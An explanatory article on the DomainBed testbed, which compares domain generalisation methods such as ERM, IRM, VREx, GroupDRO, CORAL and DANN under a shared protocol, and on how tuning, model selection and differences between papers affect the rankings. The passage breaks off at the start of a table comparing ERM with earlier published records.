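# DomainBed and whether a shared testbed changes which domain generalisation methods look best

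## What is domain generalisation, and how do its methods try to improve on ordinary training?

Domain generalisation is a machine learning task in which a model learns from labelled data gathered in several settings and must then make predictions in a setting that supplied no data. Each setting, such as a hospital, a camera position, a city or a drawing style, is a domain with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. Researchers fit the model on data from the training domains and hold back the test domain for scoring.

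Domain generalisation matters because models often fail when conditions change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, cite self-driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that learn from one hospital and do poorly in others. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a simpler example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can score well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that its link to the label changes between domains, while the animal's shape is an invariant feature because its link to the label stays the same.

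By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, an open-source testbed for image classification, to run fourteen algorithms, including ordinary training, under the same conditions. Each of the other thirteen modifies ordinary training and relies on an assumption about what stays constant when the domain changes.

### The task and its objective

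PACS, one of the standard datasets, holds 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. A researcher can hold out the sketches, train on the other three styles, and then measure accuracy on the sketches. Holding out each style in turn gives four scores, which papers usually average.

Write $f$ for the model, $P_e$ for the distribution of domain $e$, and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The risk of the model in that domain is its expected loss:

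$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

If the loss simply counts mistakes, the risk is the error rate. Ordinary training pools the examples from all $m$ training domains and minimises the average loss over them, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation, or ERM:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\left(f(x_i^e),y_i^e\right)$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of examples in domain $e$, and $n$ is the total number of examples. When the domains are the same size, this is the unweighted mean of the training risks. ERM does not use information about which domain an example came from.

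The theoretical literature sets a harder goal, which Arjovsky and colleagues write as the risk in the worst domain:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R_e(f)$$

"OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the set of every domain the model might meet. Nobody has observed most of these domains, so no one can compute the maximum over them. Researchers instead measure the risk in some unseen test domain, as Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. An average over a few held-out domains is a milder test than the worst case in the formula, and a method designed for the worst case may not have the best average.

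Domain adaptation is a related task with an easier setup, because the training algorithm also receives unlabelled inputs from the test domain. In PACS, with sketches as the test domain, an adaptation algorithm would train on the sketches without their labels, whereas a domain generalisation algorithm would have no sketches at all. Two of the best-known domain generalisation methods, CORAL and DANN, were originally developed for adaptation.

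Domains can differ in their inputs or in how those inputs relate to labels. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes but the labelling rule $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. For example, a drawn giraffe looks very different from a photographed one, but both are giraffes. The labelling rule can also change, as when a background that predicts "cow" in one country is much less predictive in another. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) call this concept shift in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, and note that the two shifts can occur together.

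### Methods that look for a stable link to the label

Many methods treat the model as two parts, a featuriser $\Phi$ that turns an input into features and a classifier $w$ that turns features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, searches for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training domain at once. Arjovsky and colleagues state it as a constrained problem:

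$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

Their small example shows why the constraint removes spurious features. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. One training domain has $\sigma^2=10$ and the other has $\sigma^2=20$. A least-squares fit of $Y$ on both inputs puts weights of about 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$ in the first domain, and about 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best weights differ, so no single predictor on both inputs satisfies the constraint. A fit on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both domains. It is also the only safe choice, because every predictor with weight on $X_2$ goes badly wrong if a new domain sets $X_2$ to a million.

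The constrained problem is hard to solve, because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\sum_{e}R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2$$

The gradient measures how fast the risk in a domain would change if one scaled the model's output up or down slightly. If the gradient is zero in every domain, no such rescaling would lower the risk in any of them, which suggests that the same classifier suits them all. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ is a setting that the researcher fixes before training, and $\lambda=0$ reduces the method to ERM.

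IRM assumes that the expected label given the features is constant across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, this carries over to unseen domains if the training domains are numerous and varied enough, but they leave the nonlinear case open. Krueger and colleagues point out another limit, which is directly relevant to datasets like PACS. If only the inputs shift and the labelling rule is the same in every domain, the full input already satisfies the IRM condition, so the constraint excludes nothing and one should not expect IRM to beat ERM.

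Krueger and colleagues propose a simpler penalty, which they call V-REx and DomainBed lists as VREx. It adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\left(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\right)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(f)$$

A model that relies on a spurious feature will do better in domains where the feature is reliable and worse where it is not, so its risks will be uneven. A large $\beta$ penalises this unevenness heavily, so training may reduce it by raising the error in the easiest domain. The method assumes that a sound rule is equally accurate in every domain. That fails when one domain is harder, for instance because a hospital's scanner produces blurred images or its records contain more wrong labels. The penalty cannot distinguish such noise from a poor fit, and it can push the model towards equally bad predictions in all domains. Krueger and colleagues found this in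 their simulations, where IRM did well and their method did poorly once the noise differed between domains. They also prove that equal risks identify the causes of the label, but only if the inputs include those causes, the domains differ through interventions on the inputs, and the examples are equally predictable throughout. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, still judged that the variance penalty lacked theoretical support, and proposed a slightly altered version that penalises the standard deviation instead.

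Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, minimises the largest of the training risks:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\{1,\dots,m\}}R_e(f)$$

DomainBed's implementation keeps a weight for each domain. At every step it multiplies each weight by an exponential of that domain's current loss and rescales the weights to sum to one, so domains with high loss gain weight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) explicitly assumes that the test distribution is some mixture of the training groups. The worst mixture is then always a single group, so it is enough to take the maximum loss over groups. When sketches are the test domain in PACS, they are hardly a mixture of the photos, paintings and cartoons used for training, so the method has to work outside the case that motivates it.

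GroupDRO can also fail to help when a network is large enough to fit every training example, because all the training risks are then near zero and the largest no longer indicates which group the model will do worst on. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label. Under standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% while ERM fell to 37.8%. The gain came from combining GroupDRO's objective with the stronger penalty, so a comparison that tuned only one of them would have missed it.

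### Methods that make features look alike across domains

Another family of methods works on the features alone. If the features of photos and cartoons follow the same distribution, the reasoning goes, then a classifier that works on one should work on the other. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how features vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss between two domains with covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ and $d$ features as

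$$\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\left\|C_S-C_T\right\|_F^2$$

The double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Training minimises this loss together with the ordinary classification loss, because a network trained on this loss alone could reduce it to zero by mapping every image to the same point. Sun and Saenko set the weight so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. Over six shifts between product photographs, camera images and webcam images, their method averaged 72.1% accuracy, against 70.1% for a network without adaptation. Their method used unlabelled images from the test domain, so the gain is evidence about adaptation rather than generalisation. In DomainBed, CORAL matches the means as well as the covariances, and it can only match the training domains to one another.

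Domain-adversarial neural networks, or DANN, replace the fixed statistic with a second classifier that learns to tell which domain an example came from. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train the featuriser (parameters $\theta_f$) and the label classifier ($\theta_y$) against this domain classifier ($\theta_d$):

$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \ L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

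$L_y$ is the loss on labels and $L_d$ is the loss on domains. Training adjusts the domain classifier's parameters to lower $L_d$, and the featuriser's parameters to raise $L_d$ while keeping $L_y$ low. This pushes the featuriser towards features that help predict the label but not the domain. A gradient reversal layer makes this easy to program. It passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation.

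The idea behind DANN comes from a theorem on domain adaptation by Ben-David and colleagues. Apart from terms that shrink as samples grow, the theorem bounds the error in the test domain by the sum of three terms: the error in the training domain, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and a term at least as large as the combined error of the best single classifier on both. DANN tries to reduce the first two terms but has no way to reduce the third. The theorem is also less relevant to domain generalisation, because DANN aligns only the training domains, and the test domain is not one of them.

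Alignment makes the strong assumption that useful features have the same distribution in every domain. Suppose dogs make up half of the photos but a tenth of the cartoons. A feature that identifies dogs perfectly will then have different distributions in the two domains, so alignment will penalise it. Krueger and colleagues point out that adversarial alignment forces the model to predict each label equally often in every domain, which is a mistake when the true proportions differ. DomainBed's C-DANN, a class-conditional variant, avoids this failure by aligning features separately within each class.

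### Blending domains and rehearsing the shift

Inter-domain Mixup leaves the loss alone and changes the data. It takes random pairs of domains, blends an example from one with an example from the other, and applies ERM to the blends. For examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$ the blend is

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. An image made of 70% photographed horse and 30% cartoon house gets the label 70% horse and 30% house. The method therefore assumes that labels change in proportion as one moves from an example in one domain to an example in another, and that a model trained on the space between the domains will also do better beyond them. Neither is obvious for images, though blending does make it harder for a network to rely on sharp cues peculiar to one style.

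Meta-learning for domain generalisation, or MLDG, rehearses the test during training. With sketches held out, a training step on PACS might run as follows. The algorithm sets cartoons aside as a pretend test domain. It computes the gradient of the loss $F$ on photos and paintings, and takes a trial step of size $\alpha$ along it. It measures the loss $G$ on cartoons at the new parameters. Then it goes back and makes the real update on the combined objective, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, write as

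$$\min_{\Theta}\ F(\Theta)+\beta\,G\left(\Theta-\alpha F'(\Theta)\right)$$

The next step may set a different domain aside. A first-order expansion of the second term shows what the objective rewards:

$$F(\Theta)+\beta G(\Theta)-\beta\alpha\,F'(\Theta)\cdot G'(\Theta)$$

The first two terms are the losses on all the domains, much as in ERM. The last is the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when a change that helps with photos and paintings also helps with cartoons. MLDG thus favours updates that help across the domains. It assumes that whatever the training domains have in common will persist in a new one, an assumption Li and colleagues attribute to existing domain generalisation methods generally. The rehearsal also assumes, more narrowly, that the shift from photos and paintings to cartoons resembles the shift to sketches.

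### Coloured MNIST, worked through

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset on which ERM is certain to fail, and it has shaped the debate ever since. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Coloured MNIST turns it into a two-class problem in three steps. Each image first gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so that a perfect reading of the digit's shape predicts the final label 75% of the time. Last, each digit gets one of two colours, and the colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list the domains as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 when they describe the dataset, but the headings of their result tables, +90%, +80% and −90%, fit the original construction.)

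Consider two simple rules, one that goes by colour and one that goes by shape, with error rates as risks.

| Rule | Error, 90% domain | Error, 80% domain | Mean training risk | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The colour rule is right 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time at test, while the shape rule is right 75% of the time in both. ERM minimises training error, so it learns the colour rule, which has a training error of 15% compared with 25% for shape. More data of the same kind would not help, because colour is the better predictor in both training domains.

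Now add a variance penalty with weight $\beta$ to the mean risk. The colour rule costs $0.15+0.0025\beta$ and the shape rule costs 0.25, so shape wins only when

$$\beta>\frac{0.25-0.15}{0.0025}=40$$

The threshold is 80 in the original formula of Krueger and colleagues, which adds up the risks instead of averaging them as this calculation does. Real networks train on a smoother loss than the error rate, which changes the threshold again. There is still a threshold below which the penalty does not affect which rule wins, and researchers cannot work it out from the training accuracies.

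The same two rules show how the other methods differ. GroupDRO also favours colour, because its worst training risk is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for shape. Krueger and colleagues describe a minimax variant of their method that can give easier domains negative weight. With weights of 1.5 on the harder domain and −0.5 on the easier one, the colour rule scores $1.5\times0.20-0.5\times0.10=0.25$, the same as shape, and more extreme weights favour shape. IRM rejects colour because the odds on the label it indicates are 9 to 1 in one domain and 4 to 1 in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both. For shape, the odds are 3 to 1 in both domains.

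Alignment works less well than one might expect because about half the digits in every domain have each colour. A feature that records only colour therefore already has the same distribution in every domain, so neither CORAL nor DANN penalises it. Aligning within each class could work in principle, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, because the digit shapes and label proportions happen to be identical across these domains.

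Results from trained networks roughly matched the arithmetic. In the experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images, so that it could not use colour, reached 73.0% at test. Krueger and colleagues kept the IRM settings but used their variance penalty instead, and reached 68.7% at test. When they minimised the worst training risk, as GroupDRO does, they reached 22.3%.

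*Fishr* (2021), a later paper that proposes a different penalty, lists those settings. A random search over 50 trials had chosen an IRM penalty weight of about 91,257, along with equally exact values for the learning rate and the width of the network. Krueger and colleagues mark Coloured MNIST results in their own table as tuned on the test set. The 66.9% therefore shows that a good setting of IRM exists, but not that anyone could find it without labels from the test domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also finds that IRMv1 fails on some variations of Coloured MNIST. The variations it tests include versions in which colour is the stable feature and shape is not.

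### Why results from before 2020 could not be compared

New methods kept setting records on natural images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected a decade of published scores, in which the PACS averages rise from 69.2% to 87.8%. This rise may not be due to better methods alone, because the papers also differed in many other ways.

The largest difference was probably the backbone, the network that turns an image into features, which is usually pre-trained on a large image collection called ImageNet. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) remark that most earlier work on PACS and on VLCS, a set of photographs from four sources, used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. Several of the newest methods to set records used the 50-layer ResNet-50. The collected scores put VREx at 71.1% on PACS, but it scored 85.8% when Krueger and colleagues reran it inside DomainBed, with a ResNet-50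 and DomainBed's other settings. Neighbouring entries in the old list often differ by a few tenths of a point (MLDG scored 70.0% and the next two methods 70.2% and 70.3%), so their order means little if the same method can gain nearly 15 points from a change of set-up.

Papers also handled data differently. In the usual version of Rotated MNIST, each domain shows digits turned by a different angle, but every domain was built from the same 1,000 digits, so models were tested on digits they had already been trained on at other angles. Some papers also used heavier augmentation than others, distorting the training images with random crops, colour changes and similar edits. Augmentation can imitate the differences between domains. For example, turning an image grey makes it a little closer to a sketch. A paper that introduced a new penalty and stronger augmentation together could easily attribute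 to the penalty a gain that came from the augmentation.

Tuning is the hardest difference to correct for, because many papers did not report it. Every method described above has at least one setting of its own, and the Coloured MNIST arithmetic shows that this setting can decide the outcome. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some researchers chose their settings by rules of thumb that no one had studied. Others did not say how they chose theirs, so they could have used the test domain. Readers therefore could not tell whether a method scored higher because it was better or because its settings had been searched more thoroughly.

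Li and colleagues observed in 2017 that pooling the training domains and ignoring their boundaries, which is ERM, could be very effective and beat many methods designed for domain generalisation. This was an early sign that the rankings overrated the specialised methods.

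## What exactly did DomainBed hold fixed?

DomainBed runs every method in the same program. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, credits it with providing a common framework for hyperparameter search and model selection, and with standardising details such as the backbone, data split and augmentation. The final version of the study, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published at the ICLR conference in 2021, covers seven image datasets and fourteen algorithms, and required training 58,000 models.

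Each algorithm connects to the program through two functions. The update function receives a minibatch, a small batch of labelled examples, from every training domain and performs one training step. The predict function turns images into predictions. Because the minibatches are all the same size, a small training domain counts as much as a large one. ERM in DomainBed therefore differs slightly from its usual formula, which averages over the pooled examples.

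### Seven datasets and fourteen algorithms

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Three strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | Art paintings, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Photographs from Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007 | 10,729 | 5 |
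| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product images, real-world images | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals at four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

The datasets have 31 domains in total, and each domain serves in turn as the test domain. In Rotated MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divide the digit images evenly among the six angles, about 11,700 per domain, so that no image appears in both training and test data. For every dataset, they pool the original training, validation and test images and draw new random splits, so their scores are not strictly comparable with scores from papers that kept the original splits.

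The algorithms are ERM, the eight alternatives described above (IRM, VREx, GroupDRO, CORAL, DANN, C-DANN, Mixup and MLDG) and five more. MMD aligns features across domains as CORAL does, but measures the gap with maximum mean discrepancy, which can detect differences beyond means and covariances. Marginal transfer learning (MTL) summarises each domain as an average and gives the classifier that average as a second input. Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) trains a separate network to produce the summary and attaches it to the image as extra channels. SagNet randomises an image's style while keeping its content. Representation self-challenging (RSC) repeatedly discards the most strongly activated features so the network has to learn from the rest.

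### One backbone and one augmentation recipe

On the five non-MNIST datasets, every algorithm starts from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz replace its last layer and fine-tune the rest, except for the batch-normalisation layers. They freeze those because they would otherwise rescale features using minibatch statistics, which differ between domains. On the two MNIST datasets, every algorithm uses a small network with four convolutional layers. They train all models with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

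The augmentation recipe crops each training image to a random size and shape, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, flips some images horizontally, varies the colours at random and turns one image in ten grey. The MNIST sets get no augmentation. In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that these domains are artificial and researchers know in advance which features carry over, so rotating the training digits would build that knowledge into the training data.

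These choices make the comparison between algorithms fair, but they limit it to what each algorithm adds to an ImageNet-pretrained network fine-tuned with substantial data augmentation. A method might help more with a weaker starting network, or less with a stronger one.

### Three ways to choose a model

Suppose sketches ($D$) are the test domain in PACS, and the other domains are photos ($A$), paintings ($B$) and cartoons ($C$). DomainBed shuffles each domain and splits it into 80% of the images ($A_1$, $B_1$, $C_1$, $D_1$) and the remaining 20% ($A_2$, $B_2$, $C_2$, $D_2$). Let $f_h(S)$ be a network trained on data $S$ with hyperparameters $h$.

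**Training-domain validation** trains a network with each candidate $h$ on the big splits of the three training domains. It keeps the one with the highest accuracy on their pooled small splits:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\ \mathrm{acc}\left(f_h(A_1\cup B_1\cup C_1),\ A_2\cup B_2\cup C_2\right)$$

This assumes that the test images resemble the training images closely enough for the same settings to suit both.

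**Leave-one-domain-out selection** trains three further networks for each $h$, and each of them goes without one training domain. It scores every network on the domain it missed and averages the three scores:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\ \tfrac{1}{3}\Big[\mathrm{acc}(f_h(B_1\cup C_1),A_1)+\mathrm{acc}(f_h(A_1\cup C_1),B_1)+\mathrm{acc}(f_h(A_1\cup B_1),C_1)\Big]$$

The final model is trained on all three training domains with the selected $h$. This selection rule assumes that domains are random draws from one population, so that success on a held-out cartoon domain predicts success on sketches.

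**Oracle selection** looks at the test domain itself:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\ \mathrm{acc}\left(f_h(A_1\cup B_1\cup C_1),\ D_2\right)$$

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz let this rule check each setting against the test data only once, at the end of training. A search of 20 settings therefore gets 20 checks and cannot stop training early when the test score happens to be high. They also tried using fewer test images for the oracle, but the results varied too much. They do not accept oracle scores as valid benchmark results. The scores can be too high because the rule uses test labels, or too low because it cannot choose an earlier checkpoint.

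Under all three rules, the final score is the chosen network's accuracy on $D_1$, the larger split of the sketches. The oracle therefore never selects a model on the images used to score it.

### One score from start to finish

Under training-domain validation, DomainBed's score for ERM on PACS is 85.5%, with a standard error of 0.2. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one of the four styles, drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and trained a network with each. They kept the network that did best on the small splits of the training styles and scored it on the held-out style. They did the same for each of the other styles, tuning from scratch each time, and averaged the four scores. They then repeated the procedure twice, with new splits, hyperparameter draws and initial weights. The 85.5% is the mean of the three averages. The means for each held-out style are 84.7% on paintings, 80.8%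 on cartoons, 97.2% on photos and 79.3% on sketches.

Four test domains, 20 settings and three repeats make 240 training runs. Only 12 of the resulting networks, one per test domain in each repeat, contribute directly to the 85.5%. Leave-one-domain-out selection needs three more networks for each of the 240 runs, or 720 extra networks in all. If the settings matched, a network trained without cartoons and sketches could be used when either one is the test domain. Sharing every such network would reduce the 720 to 360.

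The main search comes to 26,040 runs across all 31 test domains and fourteen algorithms. The other 32,000 or so of the 58,000 were presumably for leave-one-domain-out selection. But doing that selection in full would mean training 47,880 extra networks, even with the saving, so the published total is lower than the published procedure would require.

### What the error bars include

Many researchers tune a method once, then train it several times with the best settings and different random seeds. Their error bars show how much the score depends on the initial weights and the order of the data, but not how much it depends on luck in the search for settings. In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether one method might beat another only because its random search "got lucky". To account for this, they drew new random settings for each repeat.

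The difference is easy to state. Let $S$ be the test score and $H$ the collection of settings that the search happened to draw. The variance of the score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathbb{E}_H\left[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid H)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_H\left(\mathbb{E}[S\mid H]\right)$$

Rerunning fixed settings with new seeds estimates only the first part, for one particular $H$, while repeating the entire study captures both parts. The reported standard error is then the standard deviation of the three results divided by $\sqrt 3$, and it describes the method together with its tuning procedure.

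On Rotated MNIST, with the 60-degree digits as the test domain and leave-one-domain-out selection, VREx averaged 74.0% with a standard error of 20.1, while ERM reached 98.5%. Two repeats at about 94% and one at about 34% would produce these VREx figures. If the bad repeat came from an unlucky choice of settings, a researcher who tuned once and varied only the seed could have concluded that VREx was good or that it was broken, with a small error bar either way. Three repeats are still very few for estimating how often such failures happen.

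### Equal trials, unequal searches

"Fair" in DomainBed means that every algorithm gets 20 trials for each test domain. Each algorithm also gets its own search over common settings such as the learning rate, so no rival has to use values that happen to suit ERM. ARM is a partial exception, because its batch size stays at 8. These are the ranges for ERM, IRM and DANN with a ResNet-50:

| Method | Setting | Default | Search range |
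|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 to 0.00032 |
| ERM | Batch size | 32 | 8 to 45 |
| ERM | Dropout | 0 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| ERM | Weight decay | 0 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| IRM, in addition | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 100 | 0.1 to 100,000 |
| IRM, in addition | Warm-up steps | 500 | 1 to 10,000 |
| DANN, in addition | Weight $\lambda$ of the domain loss | 1 | 0.01 to 100 |
| DANN, in addition | Domain classifier: training steps | 1 | 1 to 8 |
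| DANN, in addition | Domain classifier: width | 256 | 64 to 1,024 |
| DANN, in addition | Domain classifier: depth | 3 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| DANN, in addition | Domain classifier: dropout | 0 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| DANN, in addition | Domain classifier: weight decay | 0 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| DANN, in addition | Gradient penalty | 0 | 0.01 to 10 |
| DANN, in addition | Adam's $\beta_1$ | 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |

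The search draws from the continuous ranges on a logarithmic scale, so a penalty weight between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. DANN also has separate learning rates for its featuriser and its domain classifier.

Twenty draws therefore cover ERM's four settings much more thoroughly than DANN's dozen or so. Suppose a method works only if each of four settings falls in the better half of its range. On average, one draw in 16 succeeds, so a search of 20 draws has a 72% chance of at least one success. With eight such settings, the chance drops to 8%. Real searches are usually easier, because often only one or two settings matter much and every draw tries a new value of each. Giving every method the same number of trials still favours methods with little to tune, though being hard to tune is arguably a fault in a method.

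For example, the IRM penalty weight that worked on Coloured MNIST, about 91,257, is close to the top of DomainBed's range. A single draw has roughly a 6% chance of landing within a factor of two of that value, so about three searches in ten would include no such draw. Even when a search did include a good setting, the selection rule would still have to pick it.

The search ranges also affect how closely other methods can resemble ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the ERM-like scores of most methods to settings that make them behave like ERM, such as a penalty of almost zero. IRM can also behave like ERM during its warm-up, the period before the full penalty applies. If training lasts 5,000 steps, about one draw in 13 has a longer warm-up than that, so the full penalty never takes effect. A method can therefore tie with ERM because the selected settings turned off the component that distinguishes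 it from ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz print a search range of 1 to 10,000 for Mixup's $\alpha$, which controls how evenly the method blends two images, but the default of 0.2 lies outside it. In the standard form of Mixup, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 usually leaves one image dominant, while 100 makes nearly every blend close to half and half. A search over the printed range would therefore exclude settings like the default, which usually blend images only lightly. The range may be a misprint, in which case the values used in the experiments can be found only in the code.

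To test whether 20 trials were enough, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM on PACS with 100. Its score moved from 85.5% to 85.2% under training-domain validation, from 83.0% to 84.4% under leave-one-domain-out selection, and from 86.7% to 88.0% under oracle selection. They conclude that extra trials do not improve the results significantly. This is reasonable for ERM with training-domain validation, but the other two scores rose by more than a point. The check covers only one dataset and one algorithm, which has no settings beyond those all the algorithms share, so it does not establish that 20 trials are enough for IRM or DANN.

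### The preprint has different numbers

Readers can easily pick up the wrong version of the study, because the copy on arXiv is the July 2020 preprint. In that version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare nine algorithms and train 45,900 networks. The final version adds VREx, MTL, ARM, SagNet and RSC.

The scores also changed. ERM's average over the seven datasets under training-domain validation went from 67.0% in the preprint to 66.6% at ICLR. MMD's score on DomainNet fell much further, from 39.4% (standard error 0.8) to 23.4% (standard error 9.5). The preprint's MMD score is 16 points higher than the final study supports, so the ICLR figures are the ones to use.

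### How later papers change the protocol

A paper can follow most of DomainBed's protocol and still change something that affects the ranking. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, introduce a method that trains a classifier against an adversary that searches for the worst test distribution compatible with their causal assumptions. They keep training-domain validation, 20 settings and three seeds, but leave out four of DomainBed's seven datasets. They report 240 runs each on PACS and OfficeHome, and 180 on Coloured MNIST, which has three test domains.

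Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also change the starting network. Their ResNet-50 for PACS and OfficeHome was pretrained on ImageNet with AugMix, an augmentation technique that mixes several distorted copies of an image. The rival scores come from DomainBed's published table, where the networks had the standard starting point. On OfficeHome, they report 69.3% for their method and 68.7% for CORAL. The different pretraining could easily explain this 0.6-point lead, and only rerunning CORAL from the same network would show whether it does.

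Training length is another source of differences, partly because the experimental section of the ICLR paper doesn't give the number of steps. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, a conference paper whose preprint appeared in June 2026, describe the DomainBed protocol as 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 on other datasets. They propose GENIE, an optimiser that rescales updates to stop a few parameters dominating training, and test it on the five datasets other than the MNIST pair. They report using "20 train-validation splits" with three repeats of each. Taken literally, this varies the data 20 times, whereas DomainBed varies the hyperparameters 20 times.

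Their own measurements on PACS show how much the number of steps can matter:

| Optimiser | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 69.8% | 73.9% | 75.8% |
| Adam | 84.2% | 86.1% | 84.5% |
| GENIE | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.9% |

GENIE leads at every training length, but its advantage over Adam shrinks from 4.2 points after 5,000 steps to 1.0 after 10,000. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is still improving at the end of training, so a short schedule makes it look worse than it is.

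The same paper shows that copying baselines can be risky even when two papers nominally share a protocol. In their main comparison, Cho and colleagues take the older optimisers' scores from an earlier publication that they say used the same protocol. The copied score for SGD on OfficeHome is 68.5%, but SGD scored 51.3% in their own run of 5,000 steps. The copied score for Adam on DomainNet is 43.0%, while DomainBed's table gives 40.9% for ERM, which also uses Adam.

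The software makes it easy to run less than the full sweep. Ecosyste.ms' index entry *DomainBed* has an October 2024 copy of the repository's front page, which includes instructions for a smaller sweep with five settings and one repeat. With only five settings, the chance of trying an IRM penalty near the value that worked on Coloured MNIST falls from 69% to about 25%, and a single repeat gives no error bar.

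By then contributors had expanded the collection to 32 listed algorithms or families of algorithms and eleven datasets, including satellite images and tissue scans. But the results on the front page still came from the October 2020 code used for the ICLR paper. The 18 later entries therefore have no scores in that common table, and readers must rely on comparisons by each method's own authors.

Maintenance has also slowed. As of that copy, the code had last changed on 26 July 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / facebookresearch / DomainBed issue stats*, as stored in November 2025, lists 44 accepted code contributions over the project's life, three of them in the preceding year, and no active maintainer.

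## Did ERM really come out ahead?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make two separate claims for ERM. The first is that tuned ERM has a higher average than the best scores in earlier papers. Those scores came from other research groups, who used different networks and chose their models differently. The second is that no method beats ERM by more than one point when all fourteen run under the same conditions. ERM comes fifth in that controlled comparison.

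### ERM against the published records

The first claim covers four datasets. The best published scores that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found came from DIVA on Rotated MNIST, G2DM on VLCS, RSC on PACS and DDAIG on OfficeHome. They compared these with ERM's scores under training-domain validation:

| Dataset | Best published score | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
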